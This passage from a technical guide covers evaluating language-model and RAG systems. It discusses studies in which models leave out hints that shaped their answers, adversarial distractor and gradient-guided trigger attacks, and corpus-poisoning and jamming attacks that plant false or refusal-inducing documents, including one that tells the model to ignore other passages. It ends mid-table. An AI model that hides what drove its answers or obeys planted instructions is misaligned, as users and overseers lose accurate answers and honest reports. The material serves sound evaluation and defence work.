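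Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, established the approach of biasing a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions the bias. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

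Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the rate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

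*Lie to Me* (March 2026), a larger test, found higher rates of faithful reasoning. It covers twelve models and 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. A judge based on Claude Sonnet rated the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported for a model of the same name. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore probably comes from their hints and scoring, not from more faithful reasoning. The choice of scorer also affected the results within *Lie to Me*. A second method, which judged the same reasoning in two stages, gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of two related models. The Claude Sonnet judge gave OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0% and the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think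 56.9%, while the two-stage method gave them 71.9% and 80.2%. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint, because reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without identifying it as the basis for the answer. As with citation judges, someone should label a sample by hand before relying on either score.

### Attacking explanations of images

Another way to test an explanation is to change the input in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the explanation still makes sense. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to systems that answer a question about a picture and give a short reason. Asked why a woman on a ski slope was wearing goggles, one system answered that they protected her eyes. When "wearing" was replaced with "using", it answered that she was taking a photograph, because she was using a camera.

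The researchers automated such changes by replacing words in the question with near-synonyms. They also edited the pictures, removing an object that appeared in the explanation but not in the question or the answer. A robust system should give a different reason that fits the edited picture. When they removed the people from one photograph, the system still correctly answered that the photo wasn't old, but gave the reason that it was in black and white. That reason contradicts both the answer and the picture, which was in colour.

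These edits harmed explanations more than answers. On the VQA-X dataset, accuracy was 70.1% after the edits, compared with 72.6% and 74.1% under two existing attacks that alter the image in other ways. The system could still answer correctly but give a poor reason. Among correctly answered questions, explanations scored 2.39 for correctness, compared with about 3.0 under the other attacks.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The systems were based on DistilGPT2, a very small language model, and the researchers left larger models for future work. Some word changes altered the question's meaning. In one example, "event" became "invitational", and a system could reasonably answer "no" to the new question. The edited pictures also lacked an object mentioned in the original explanation, so comparing new explanations with old ones may exaggerate the harm. An explanation that misdescribes the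 picture could still be faithful to the model's reasoning if the model had misread the picture in the same way.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

Stated reasoning can be useful even if it fails the hint test, which detects one kind of omission. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still correctly report other steps the answer depended on. When a question needs several steps of calculation, the model may be unable to reach the answer without writing them down. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier research in which models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and produced it after the fact for others.

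An assessor who can edit the reasoning can find out which applies. Suppose the leave assistant has to work out the entitlement of someone who started in March and works three days a week. The assessor changes one intermediate figure in its reasoning and lets it continue. If the final number changes accordingly, the answer depends on that step. If it stays the same, either the model corrected the error or the answer didn't depend on the step. The result may differ for questions that the assistant can answer from a single sentence in the handbook, so those need a separate test.

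Reading the reasoning is therefore a better way to find faults than to rule them out. If the assistant writes that it chose 30 days because the employee suggested it, the assessor has good grounds to investigate, but the suggestion may have decided the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. At the average rates in *Lie to Me*, if hints changed 100 answers, the reasoning would acknowledge the hint in about 70 or 83 of them, depending on the scorer. An assessor could learn from this that a system follows hints, but couldn't conclude that a particular answer was unaffected because its reasoning didn't mention one.

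## Building adversarial questions and passages

The planting probe and the hint test help show how a system reached its answer. The assessor uses adversarial tests to look for inputs on which the system fails, and has to make those inputs hard but fair.

### What makes an altered question valid

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function $A$ that takes a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and its correct answer $a$, and sometimes the model $f$ as well, and returns altered versions of the paragraph, question and answer. Adversarial accuracy is the average score $v$ on the altered versions of all $n$ test items:

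$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v\bigl(A(p_i, q_i, a_i, f),\, f\bigr)$$

A test item with an altered question or passage must meet two requirements. A person reading it must still judge its reference answer to be correct, or a good system will lose marks for answering correctly. The item must also stay close to the original, or a lower score could simply mean that the new question tests something harder.

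In attacks on image classifiers, researchers can meet both requirements by adding noise too faint to see. Text has no equivalent, because changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang therefore kept the original wording of the question and paragraph and added a distractor sentence to the end of the paragraph. The distractor can resemble the question as closely as they like, provided it doesn't contradict the correct answer. They avoided inserting it in the middle because it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

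### How AddSent writes a distractor

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Change the meaning of the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one.** The program sorts answers into 26 types and has one fake answer ready for each. In this case it is "Central Park".
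3. **Combine them into a statement.** About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people correct and check it.** Five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model and uses the one that produces the worst answer.

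If the program finds no word to change, or no version survives the check, the question stays as it was.

This procedure caused the fall from 75.4% to 36.4% across sixteen early models. Jia and Liang studied four of them closely and found that 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added distractor sentence.

They also found that many of the questions the models still answered correctly were short. Changing one word in a short question can leave the distractor with little in common with the original question, so a model that only matches words would also answer correctly. An assessor should check how many of the question's words each distractor repeats before giving a system credit for ignoring it.

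### Why scoring the worst of several attempts needs a baseline

Crowd workers took the same test, and their F1 score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. The distractors explain little of this drop, because people took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of their new errors. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each item, so a mistake on any version lowers the score.

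A variant called AddOneSent adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model. People scored 89.2% on it, 3.4 points below their original score. The sixteen models averaged 46.6%, a loss of almost 29 points. This is the fairer comparison, and the gap between people and the models of the time is still large. Selecting the worst version instead lowered both groups' scores by about ten more points.

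Current language models often give different answers to the same question, so they have this problem too. Suppose the leave assistant answers a question correctly on 95% of runs and its errors are random. If the assessor adds five different distractors and keeps the worst answer, the expected score is $0.95^5$, or 77%, even if none of the distractors has any effect. The assessor can measure this effect by asking the unaltered question five times, keeping the worst answer, and comparing the two scores. Scoring human answers the same way shows how much of the remaining loss comes from items that confuse people too.

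### Other ways to build a test

Rewording a question tests whether a system is oversensitive to wording. Jia and Liang rejected this approach because automatic paraphrases too often changed the meaning. Language models now write much more fluent paraphrases, but these can still change the meaning. "How much leave can I carry over?" and "How much leave can I save up?" may have different answers in the handbook, so someone has to check that the questions in each pair mean the same thing.

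Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a system needs and writes templates for each, which a program fills in to produce hundreds of items. There are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple questions with known answers, such as "I work {number} days a week. How much leave do I get?"
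- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as a typing error or a different employee's name.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, more years of service should never reduce the entitlement.

Invariance and directional tests don't need reference answers, so they are useful when nobody has worked out an answer for every case. In a user study, practitioners using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. However, templates can only reveal faults that somebody thought to test for.

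**Word swaps guided by gradients.** *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) finds damaging edits without trying every possible word. Let $L$ be the model's loss, which rises as the model becomes less sure of the correct answer, and let $e_w$ be the vector that represents word $w$. Replacing $w$ with $w'$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{w'} - e_w)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_w} L$$

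This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line around the current word, so one gradient calculation is enough to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement. The estimate can be poor because word vectors are far apart, so it is sensible to run the model on the top few candidates and keep the swap that raises the loss most. The formula also doesn't ensure that a swap preserves meaning. A swap of "full-time" for "part-time" might rank first, for example, and the changed answer would then be correct.

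In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the same estimate to search for a single phrase that misleads a model on a set of questions. They averaged the gradients over many examples, replaced the words of the phrase one by one, and repeated. One such phrase, added to SQuAD paragraphs, made a model give the same violent answer to 72% of the questions that began with "why". The search requires the model's weights, but the phrases also worked on other models, so an assessor can search on an open model and try the result on a closed one. The empty phrases that Mudrakarta and colleagues chose using attributions are a simpler version of this attack.

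In *Trick Me If You Can* (2019), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions while an interface showed them the model's guesses and the words behind them. The writers could see which clue led the model to the answer and reword it. The questions looked ordinary to people, but the models answered them poorly, which the researchers confirmed in live matches between people and computers. The explanations helped writers build an adversarial test, and the model's responses let them quickly discover when a highlighted word didn't matter.

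In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 36,000 reading comprehension questions that people wrote to fool one of three successively stronger models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) made this process continuous, with people writing new questions to fool newer models as they replace the old ones.

| Method | What it requires | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
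| Distractors written in advance | Control over the context | Comparing several systems on the same items |
| Templates | A list of required abilities; any form of access | Testing known rules in large numbers |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Full weights | Measuring sensitivity to small edits |
| Universal phrases | Full weights of one model | Looking for a single phrase that causes many failures |
| Questions written against the live system | Skilled writers and repeated access | Finding faults nobody has thought of |

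### Distractors and recent models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to eleven existing test sets: a random document, a random chat history, and a "hard negative" that a language model wrote to resemble the question. The table shows scores on the three sets closest to a RAG system's task, without a distractor and with a hard negative. SealQA has factual questions on which web searches give conflicting or unhelpful results, and questions in the other two sets need facts from several documents.

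| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |

The Gemini models lost more than 35 points on the two multi-document sets but very little on SealQA. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost the most on SealQA. Adding a random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by no more than three points on any of the three sets, but it lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG from 70.0 to 41.0, far below its score with a hard negative. No model was consistently robust or fragile across these conditions, so an assessor needs to test the combination of system, question type and distractor that will occur in use.

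The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the largest drop for Gemini-2.5-Pro was 38.3%. Lee and colleagues also average scores across the eleven sets with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can dominate. Much of the small model's overall drop comes from one tool-use test, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an arithmetic mean, its overall drop is about 45% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is about 29%.

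They also report that random text is enough to make models misbehave, citing Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, which tests whether answers reflect social stereotypes. But in their results that fall occurred with hard negatives, and the score with a random document was 90.0. A finding more directly relevant to search assistants is that giving a model tools such as a retriever improved its results on clean inputs but made them worse when the input contained distractors.

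Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how much accuracy falls as the share of misleading passages grows. They hid one passage containing the answer among many others and kept the total length fixed. The misleading passages ("hard" distractors) were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The remaining space held a repeated filler sentence or, in other runs, random Wikipedia passages. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Natural Questions, with the repeated sentence as filler and a context of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), which is roughly a thousand passages.

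| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | All hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 |

Half or more of each model's total loss came from the first tenth of the hard distractors. Gao and colleagues explain this with the way a model divides its attention. Let $h$ be the share of distractors that are hard. The attention on the passage with the answer is

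$$\alpha(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-h)\,a + h\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are easy, $b$ the total if all are hard, and $c$ the pull of the instructions and the question. When $b$ is much larger than $a$, even a small $h$ makes the denominator large, and further increases matter less and less. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, they estimated that a hard distractor token attracts about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. At $h = 0.1$, hard distractors would then account for 97% of all the attention that distractors receive.

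The formula fits the shape of the decline better than its size. With a constant ratio of 340, attention on the right passage would fall by about three-quarters when 1% of the distractors are hard, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by just 1.5 points. Models can evidently answer with much less attention on the right passage than they normally give it.

How these results apply depends heavily on context length. The leave assistant receives ten passages, and nearly all the wrong ones will be hard because a retriever picks passages that resemble the question. The closest condition in the study is a context of 4,000 tokens, about thirty passages, with only hard distractors. There Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5%, compared with 89.0% with filler alone, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.0%, compared with 93.0%. At that length, 10% hard distractors did not measurably change Llama-3.1-8B's score. Each score rests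 on 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps. Starting with a context of 131,000 tokens, they removed either hard or random distractors in steps. Both approaches raised accuracy by nearly the same amount until the context was down to 47,000 tokens, which means the improvement came from the shorter context. Removing hard distractors helped more than removing random ones only when almost no hard distractors were left. When a vendor credits a filter with better answers, an assessor should compare it with one that removes the same number of passages at random.

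Distractor rules barely reduced the strongest models' accuracy on a pure reasoning task. For *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 logic problems in which a model reads a set of rules and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The distractors mention some of the same properties as the real rules but cannot change the answer. For example, a distractor might copy a rule about students who have passed an exam and are taking a certain course, but replace the course with a property that appears nowhere else.

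Adding twenty such rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 99.65% to 98.78%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.94% to 76.56%, and Qwen3-32B's from 76.74% to 50.35%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 98.09% to 96.35% with high reasoning effort and from 68.06% to 54.69% with reasoning turned off, so an assessor should test a system with the settings its users will have.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the longer text caused the drop in score by giving Qwen3-32B the original problems with 600 tokens of filler, about as long as the twenty rules. It scored 75.69%, almost as much as without the filler, so the rules themselves caused the drop. Because these problems state every premise explicitly, we can learn little from them about how a system chooses between two plausible web pages.

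A model's familiarity with the subject also affects the result. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about the headquarters, founding year, industry and leaders of 2,135 listed companies. Irrelevant text in the context turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but less often than false facts did. Larger models resisted it better, and models were generally more robust on companies from stock markets they had more prior knowledge of. The leave assistant's model has no prior knowledge of an unpublished handbook, so a test about famous companies may underestimate how often irrelevant text leads it to a wrong answer.

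### Stress tests with medical cases

Real questions often contain confusing material that nobody added on purpose. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases, once in clean form and once with a realistic complication. The six kinds of complication were irrelevant detail, colloquial wording, a patient who contradicts the clinical findings, emotional language, events out of order, and a change in the patient's demographics.

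The models performed similarly on the clean cases, where five of the seven answered 39 of 40 questions about clinical priority correctly, but they differed more when the cases contained contradictions. Shen and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of initially correct judgments that became wrong under stress. It was 5.9% for DeepSeek, 10.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15.0% for Qwen3-Max and 27.3% for GPT-5. In one case, blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 abandoned the correct diagnosis.

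Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable caused this, but they didn't test that explanation. The rate is also based on only nine reversals. A patient's denial is evidence, even if weak, so a clinician should confirm that the original diagnosis is still correct for each altered case.

Additional training on medical text made one small model more likely to reverse correct judgments when the patient contradicted the findings, though someone choosing a system for a clinic might well expect such training to help. Qwen3-8B reversed 27.3% of its correct judgments, while a version with additional medical training reversed 14 of 28.

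Shen and colleagues also warn that a low flip rate can be misleading. A compressed model, Qwen-Int4, had one of the lowest flip rates but did badly on an index of how well a model extracts information from a noisy account. They conclude that its judgments were "absent, not stable". That conclusion is too strong for the priority questions, because the model got 39 of 40 right on the clean versions and reversed only one of them. Its extraction score came from a different set of cases, and the index also rewards short output, so a wordy model can score badly without missing anything. Still, a model that always gives the same answer would have a flip rate of zero, so an assessor should report accuracy under stress alongside the flip rate.

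### How an adversarial test can mislead

Jia and Liang read 100 of the failures that AddSent caused in one model and found one invalid item, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and left the meaning unchanged. This rate is low partly because the model failed so often on valid items.

Wrong reference answers can account for a larger share of a system's apparent failures as the system improves. Suppose 2% of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer and a system gets 95% of the other 980 right. It fails 49 valid questions and is also marked wrong on any of the 20 faulty ones it answers correctly, so faulty questions could make up as much as 29% of its apparent failures. If the system improves to 99%, it fails about 10 valid questions, and that maximum rises to two-thirds. A test that keeps only the questions a strong model fails will therefore collect faulty questions.

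Careless marking has the same effect. When Gao and colleagues marked 200 answers on one dataset by looking for the exact reference text, they rejected 36 correct answers for reasons such as "3" instead of "three". A language-model judge rejected far fewer correct answers, 17 in a sample of 400.

In some tests, a strong model's results are evidence that the items are valid. Zheng and colleagues had a theorem prover check every logic problem after translation into English and back, then read 50 of them and found no errors. A sample of 50 could easily miss an error rate of several per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 99% of the reference answers, which would be very unlikely if many of them were wrong.

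**Tests built against one model.** Jia and Liang used a program to search for any string of words that would mislead a particular model. When two models were tested on these strings, their ranking depended on which model the program had attacked. The table shows both models' F1 scores on each set of strings.

| Model the search attacked | Match-LSTM's score | BiDAF's score |
|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
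| BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |

Without an attack, the two models scored similarly, at 71.4 and 75.5. Anyone who saw only one row of this table would conclude that one was robust and the other useless. AddSent's grammatical sentences were fairer, since those that made one model fail usually made the others fail too. But each model still did worst or nearly worst on the set built against it. A vendor could exploit this by publishing a test built from a competitor's failures.

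A published test can become less useful over time because developers may train on it, deliberately or because it is on the web. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with AddSent's distractors in its training data, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and changed the fake answers. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the original. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like "Jeff Dean".

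Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using adversarially collected questions to measure ability. If people keep only the questions that current models fail, those models are guaranteed to score low, and the score reveals little about how well they can do the task. The selection also removes questions that test what those models already handle, so a later system could lose one of these abilities, such as reading dates correctly, without losing a point. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks that cover the task properly, with reliable reference answers and enough questions to detect small differences, and they argue that adversarial collection provides none of these.

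Their argument is strong when the score is meant to rank systems by general ability. It is weaker when an assessor wants to know whether the leave assistant can break its contract, because a single valid failure shows that it can. However, the assessor would be wrong to report a 40% failure rate on selected questions as the rate at which employees would get wrong answers. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of real questions.

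### Keeping a test fair and current

Several of these faults are fairly easy to fix. Someone who knows the subject should read every apparent failure and a sample of the successes, because correcting mistakes among the failures alone can raise the score but never lower it. To compare systems, the assessor can use distractors chosen without querying any of the systems, as AddOneSent does, or combine failures from several models and report the results for each model's failures separately. A private set of items with different wording and distractor positions guards against systems that have trained on the published ones.

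Deciding whether an old test is still useful requires knowing how hard it is for people as well as models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for this, AdvScore, in *Is Your Benchmark Truly Adversarial?* It rests on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each respondent and the difficulty of each question together. In a standard version, the probability that respondent $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

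$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the respondent's skill, $\beta_j$ the question's difficulty and $\gamma_j$ how sharply the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. A question is adversarial to the extent that people are more likely than models to get it right.

On a question with $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, people with a skill of 1.5 have an 82% chance of answering correctly and a model with a skill of $-0.5$ has a 38% chance, a gap of 44 points. When a new model reaches a skill of 1.5, the gap disappears and the question is no longer adversarial, even if people and the model both still get it wrong sometimes. The method can also flag poor questions, because skilled respondents do no better than unskilled ones on a question with a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to 9,347 human responses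 and the predictions of ten language models, and tracked how the gap changed between 2020 and 2024.

A question's AdvScore depends on which people take part, since a question may be easy for trivia experts and hard for most users. A high AdvScore is also a poor guide to which questions matter most in use. If the handbook's rule on carrying over leave confuses employees as much as it confuses the assistant, a question about it would score near zero, and a test designer might drop it. But employees are unlikely to notice a wrong answer, so an assessor has good reason to keep the question.

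## Testing resistance to planted documents

Outsiders can often write the documents that a RAG system retrieves. A web-search assistant draws on pages that anyone can publish, and a company's assistant may search customer reviews or a wiki that every employee can edit. An attacker can try to change the system's answers by adding documents to the collection, without touching the model or the user's question. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. A system can do well on the earlier tests and still be vulnerable, because a system that faithfully follows its passages will also follow a false one.

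### Stating who the attacker is

An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. It should answer four questions:

- Who can add documents, and does anyone check them first?
- How many can they add for each question they want to affect?
- What do they know about the retriever and the wording of users' questions, and can they query the system and revise their documents?
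- Do they want a particular wrong answer, no answer, or a useless one?

For the leave assistant, the attacker might be an employee who wants it to overstate the leave entitlement. This employee can add three pages to the company wiki and question the assistant freely, but doesn't know which retriever it uses. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who may also want to extract private documents or bias answers against a group of people, but those aims need other tests.

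Some attackers target questions they know in advance, while others target any future question about a topic. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that 31 of 64 attack papers covered targets not fixed in advance, but only 2 of 56 defence papers did. A vendor that claims to have a tested defence has therefore probably tested it on a fixed list of questions.

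### Two hurdles and three figures

A planted document has to clear two hurdles. The retriever must return it, and the model must then believe it, meaning that it gives the answer the document was written to produce. The attack success rate is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed, given retrieved})$$

Suppose an assessor plants one false document for each of 100 questions about leave. If 80 of them reach the model and its answers follow 48 of those, the retrieval rate is 80%, the belief rate is 60%, and the attack succeeds 48% of the time. The table shows how two hypothetical defences would change these figures.

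| Defence | Retrieved | Believed once retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| A filter that removes half the planted documents | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| A vote among separate answers that halves belief | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 12% |

If attackers learn to get every document past the retriever and the filter, attack success rises to 60% with the filter but only 30% with the vote, even though the two defenses look equally good in the table. The last row also depends on the assumption that documents that get past the filter are no more convincing than the rest, which may be optimistic.

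The assessor should also report accuracy on questions that nobody has attacked, with the defence switched on, because a system can achieve an attack success rate of zero by declining every question. As in the removal tests, the assessor should run each question on the untouched collection before planting any documents.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later studies. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five false texts per question among millions of genuine ones. Their attacker could not read the collection or query the system's model. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2, in per cent, when the attacker also didn't know the retriever.

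| Dataset | Genuine texts | Accuracy before the attack | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70 | 96 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80 | 100 | 99 |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83 | 89 | 91 |

An attacker who knew which retriever the system used did no better with this model, scoring 97%, 94% and 90%, so keeping the retriever secret would not have helped protect it.

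The retriever returned five passages per question, and there were five planted texts, so nearly everything the model read was false. The experiment shows that an attacker can take over the whole context, but it reveals little about how a model responds when false passages are mixed with genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly objects that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved passages. That condition looks slightly too strict. When Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, repeated the attack with about a fifth of the retrieved passages planted, it still succeeded on 46% of Natural Questions items against an undefended Mistral-7B. That is far below 97%, however, so the share of planted passages should always be reported alongside the success rate.

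Zou and colleagues also tried texts that weren't designed both to be retrieved and to mislead the model. Texts that matched the question but made no false claim were always retrieved on Natural Questions, but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Strings optimised to steer the model were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false statements, written with no special effort to get them retrieved, succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA, so ordinary misinformation can evidently be retrieved and mislead the model without any engineering.

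An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions was 92% instead of 97%.

### Attacks that make a system refuse

An attacker may want a system to give no answer rather than a false one. For example, a business might want an assistant to say nothing about its bad reviews. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* and point out that users can't fact-check a refusal. Refusals are also common, so one caused by an attack looks normal.

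The attacker plants a single "blocker" document for a known question, and can query the system and revise the document repeatedly. The retriever returned the blocker for its own question more than 97% of the time and never for the other questions tested. A question counted as jammed if the system had answered it before the attack but refused afterward. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the dataset, the retriever and the type of refusal. Since the retriever nearly always returned the blocker, almost all of that variation came from whether the model refused once it was given the blocker.

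Blockers built for one of these six models rarely worked on another, jamming at most 19% of questions. Testing a different product with published blockers will therefore make it look safer than it is, as with other tests built against one model. Blockers that the researchers built directly against commercial models of the time jammed three of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini, one for GPT-4o and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ten questions are too few to compare the models.

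A simpler blocker used an instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse. It did better than the optimised documents in many settings, reaching a 90% success rate in some, but it works only on models that follow instructions found in retrieved text. Developers train models against this, so an assessor should test planted instructions and planted claims separately. A general safety score can't replace either test. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to jamming, possibly because those scores partly reward refusing readily.

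Similarity scores are also a poor way to count jammed answers. When asked how many seasons of *Goliath* there are, one model wrote a long refusal that discussed the show. This refusal had a similarity of 0.78 to the original, informative answer, but only 0.34 to the refusal the attacker was aiming for. The researchers used a language model to judge the answers instead.

### Answers that are fluent but useless

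A monitor that counts refusals would detect a jammed system but miss what *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls a soft failure. In the paper's example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The attacked system discusses the song fluently, mentions invented disagreements between sources, and never commits to an answer. A user would probably conclude that the collection lacked the information.

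The experiments used one planted document per question and 100 questions from each of three datasets, limited to questions the system had already answered properly. The planted document was among the top five passages 94% to 100% of the time. Between 80% and 98% of the answers became soft failures, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. The main results come from Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which are old and small, and the tests on commercial models were limited.

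A language model judge scored how useful each answer was, and these scores determined which answers counted as soft failures. The attack also used the scores to improve its documents, so some documents may lower the scores by exploiting the judge's biases instead of making answers worse. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings and other judge models, which reduces this concern.

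Deciding what the system should have done is harder, because reporting a disagreement between sources can be the right response to a false claim. If a planted wiki page states that the leave rules are under dispute, the assistant could say that the handbook gives 25 days and that a wiki page describes the rules as disputed. An answer that said only that sources differ would be useless. The contract should therefore require the assistant to give the handbook's figure whenever there is one, and the assessor should score answers on whether they include it.

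### Defences and what they cost

**Filtering** is meant to remove planted documents before the model reads them. One common filter discards the texts with the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. This is suited to catching the garbled strings that some attacks produce. Zhang and colleagues tested it on their own planted documents, which were fluent, and found an AUC of 0.548 on Natural Questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.760 on HotpotQA. On a set of financial questions the AUC was 0.197. The planted documents there tended to have lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so the filter would have discarded the genuine ones first.

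Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need to know a question's exact wording. Retrieving more passages to dilute the planted one didn't help. With Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 86% to 92% as the number of passages grew from four to ten.

**Answering separately and aggregating** limits the influence of a planted document that has been retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that occur in many of them. If the leave assistant answers from each of ten passages separately, one planted page can change only one of the ten answers.

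But the method works only if the correct answer gets the most votes. If seven passages give 25 days, a planted page claiming 30 loses. If only one handbook page states the entitlement and the other eight passages don't mention it, the vote is tied at one each. The method also works poorly when no single group contains everything needed for the answer, such as both the employee's grade and the entitlement for that grade.

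Tan and colleagues compared several defences, including their own method, PRA-RAG, under the PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG and RAGForensics filter passages partly by using a language model's judgement of them. The table gives percentages on Natural Questions for two small models.

| Defence | Mistral-7B accuracy, no attack | Mistral-7B accuracy, attacked | Mistral-7B attack success | Vicuna-7B accuracy, no attack | Vicuna-7B accuracy, attacked | Vicuna-7B attack success |
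|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
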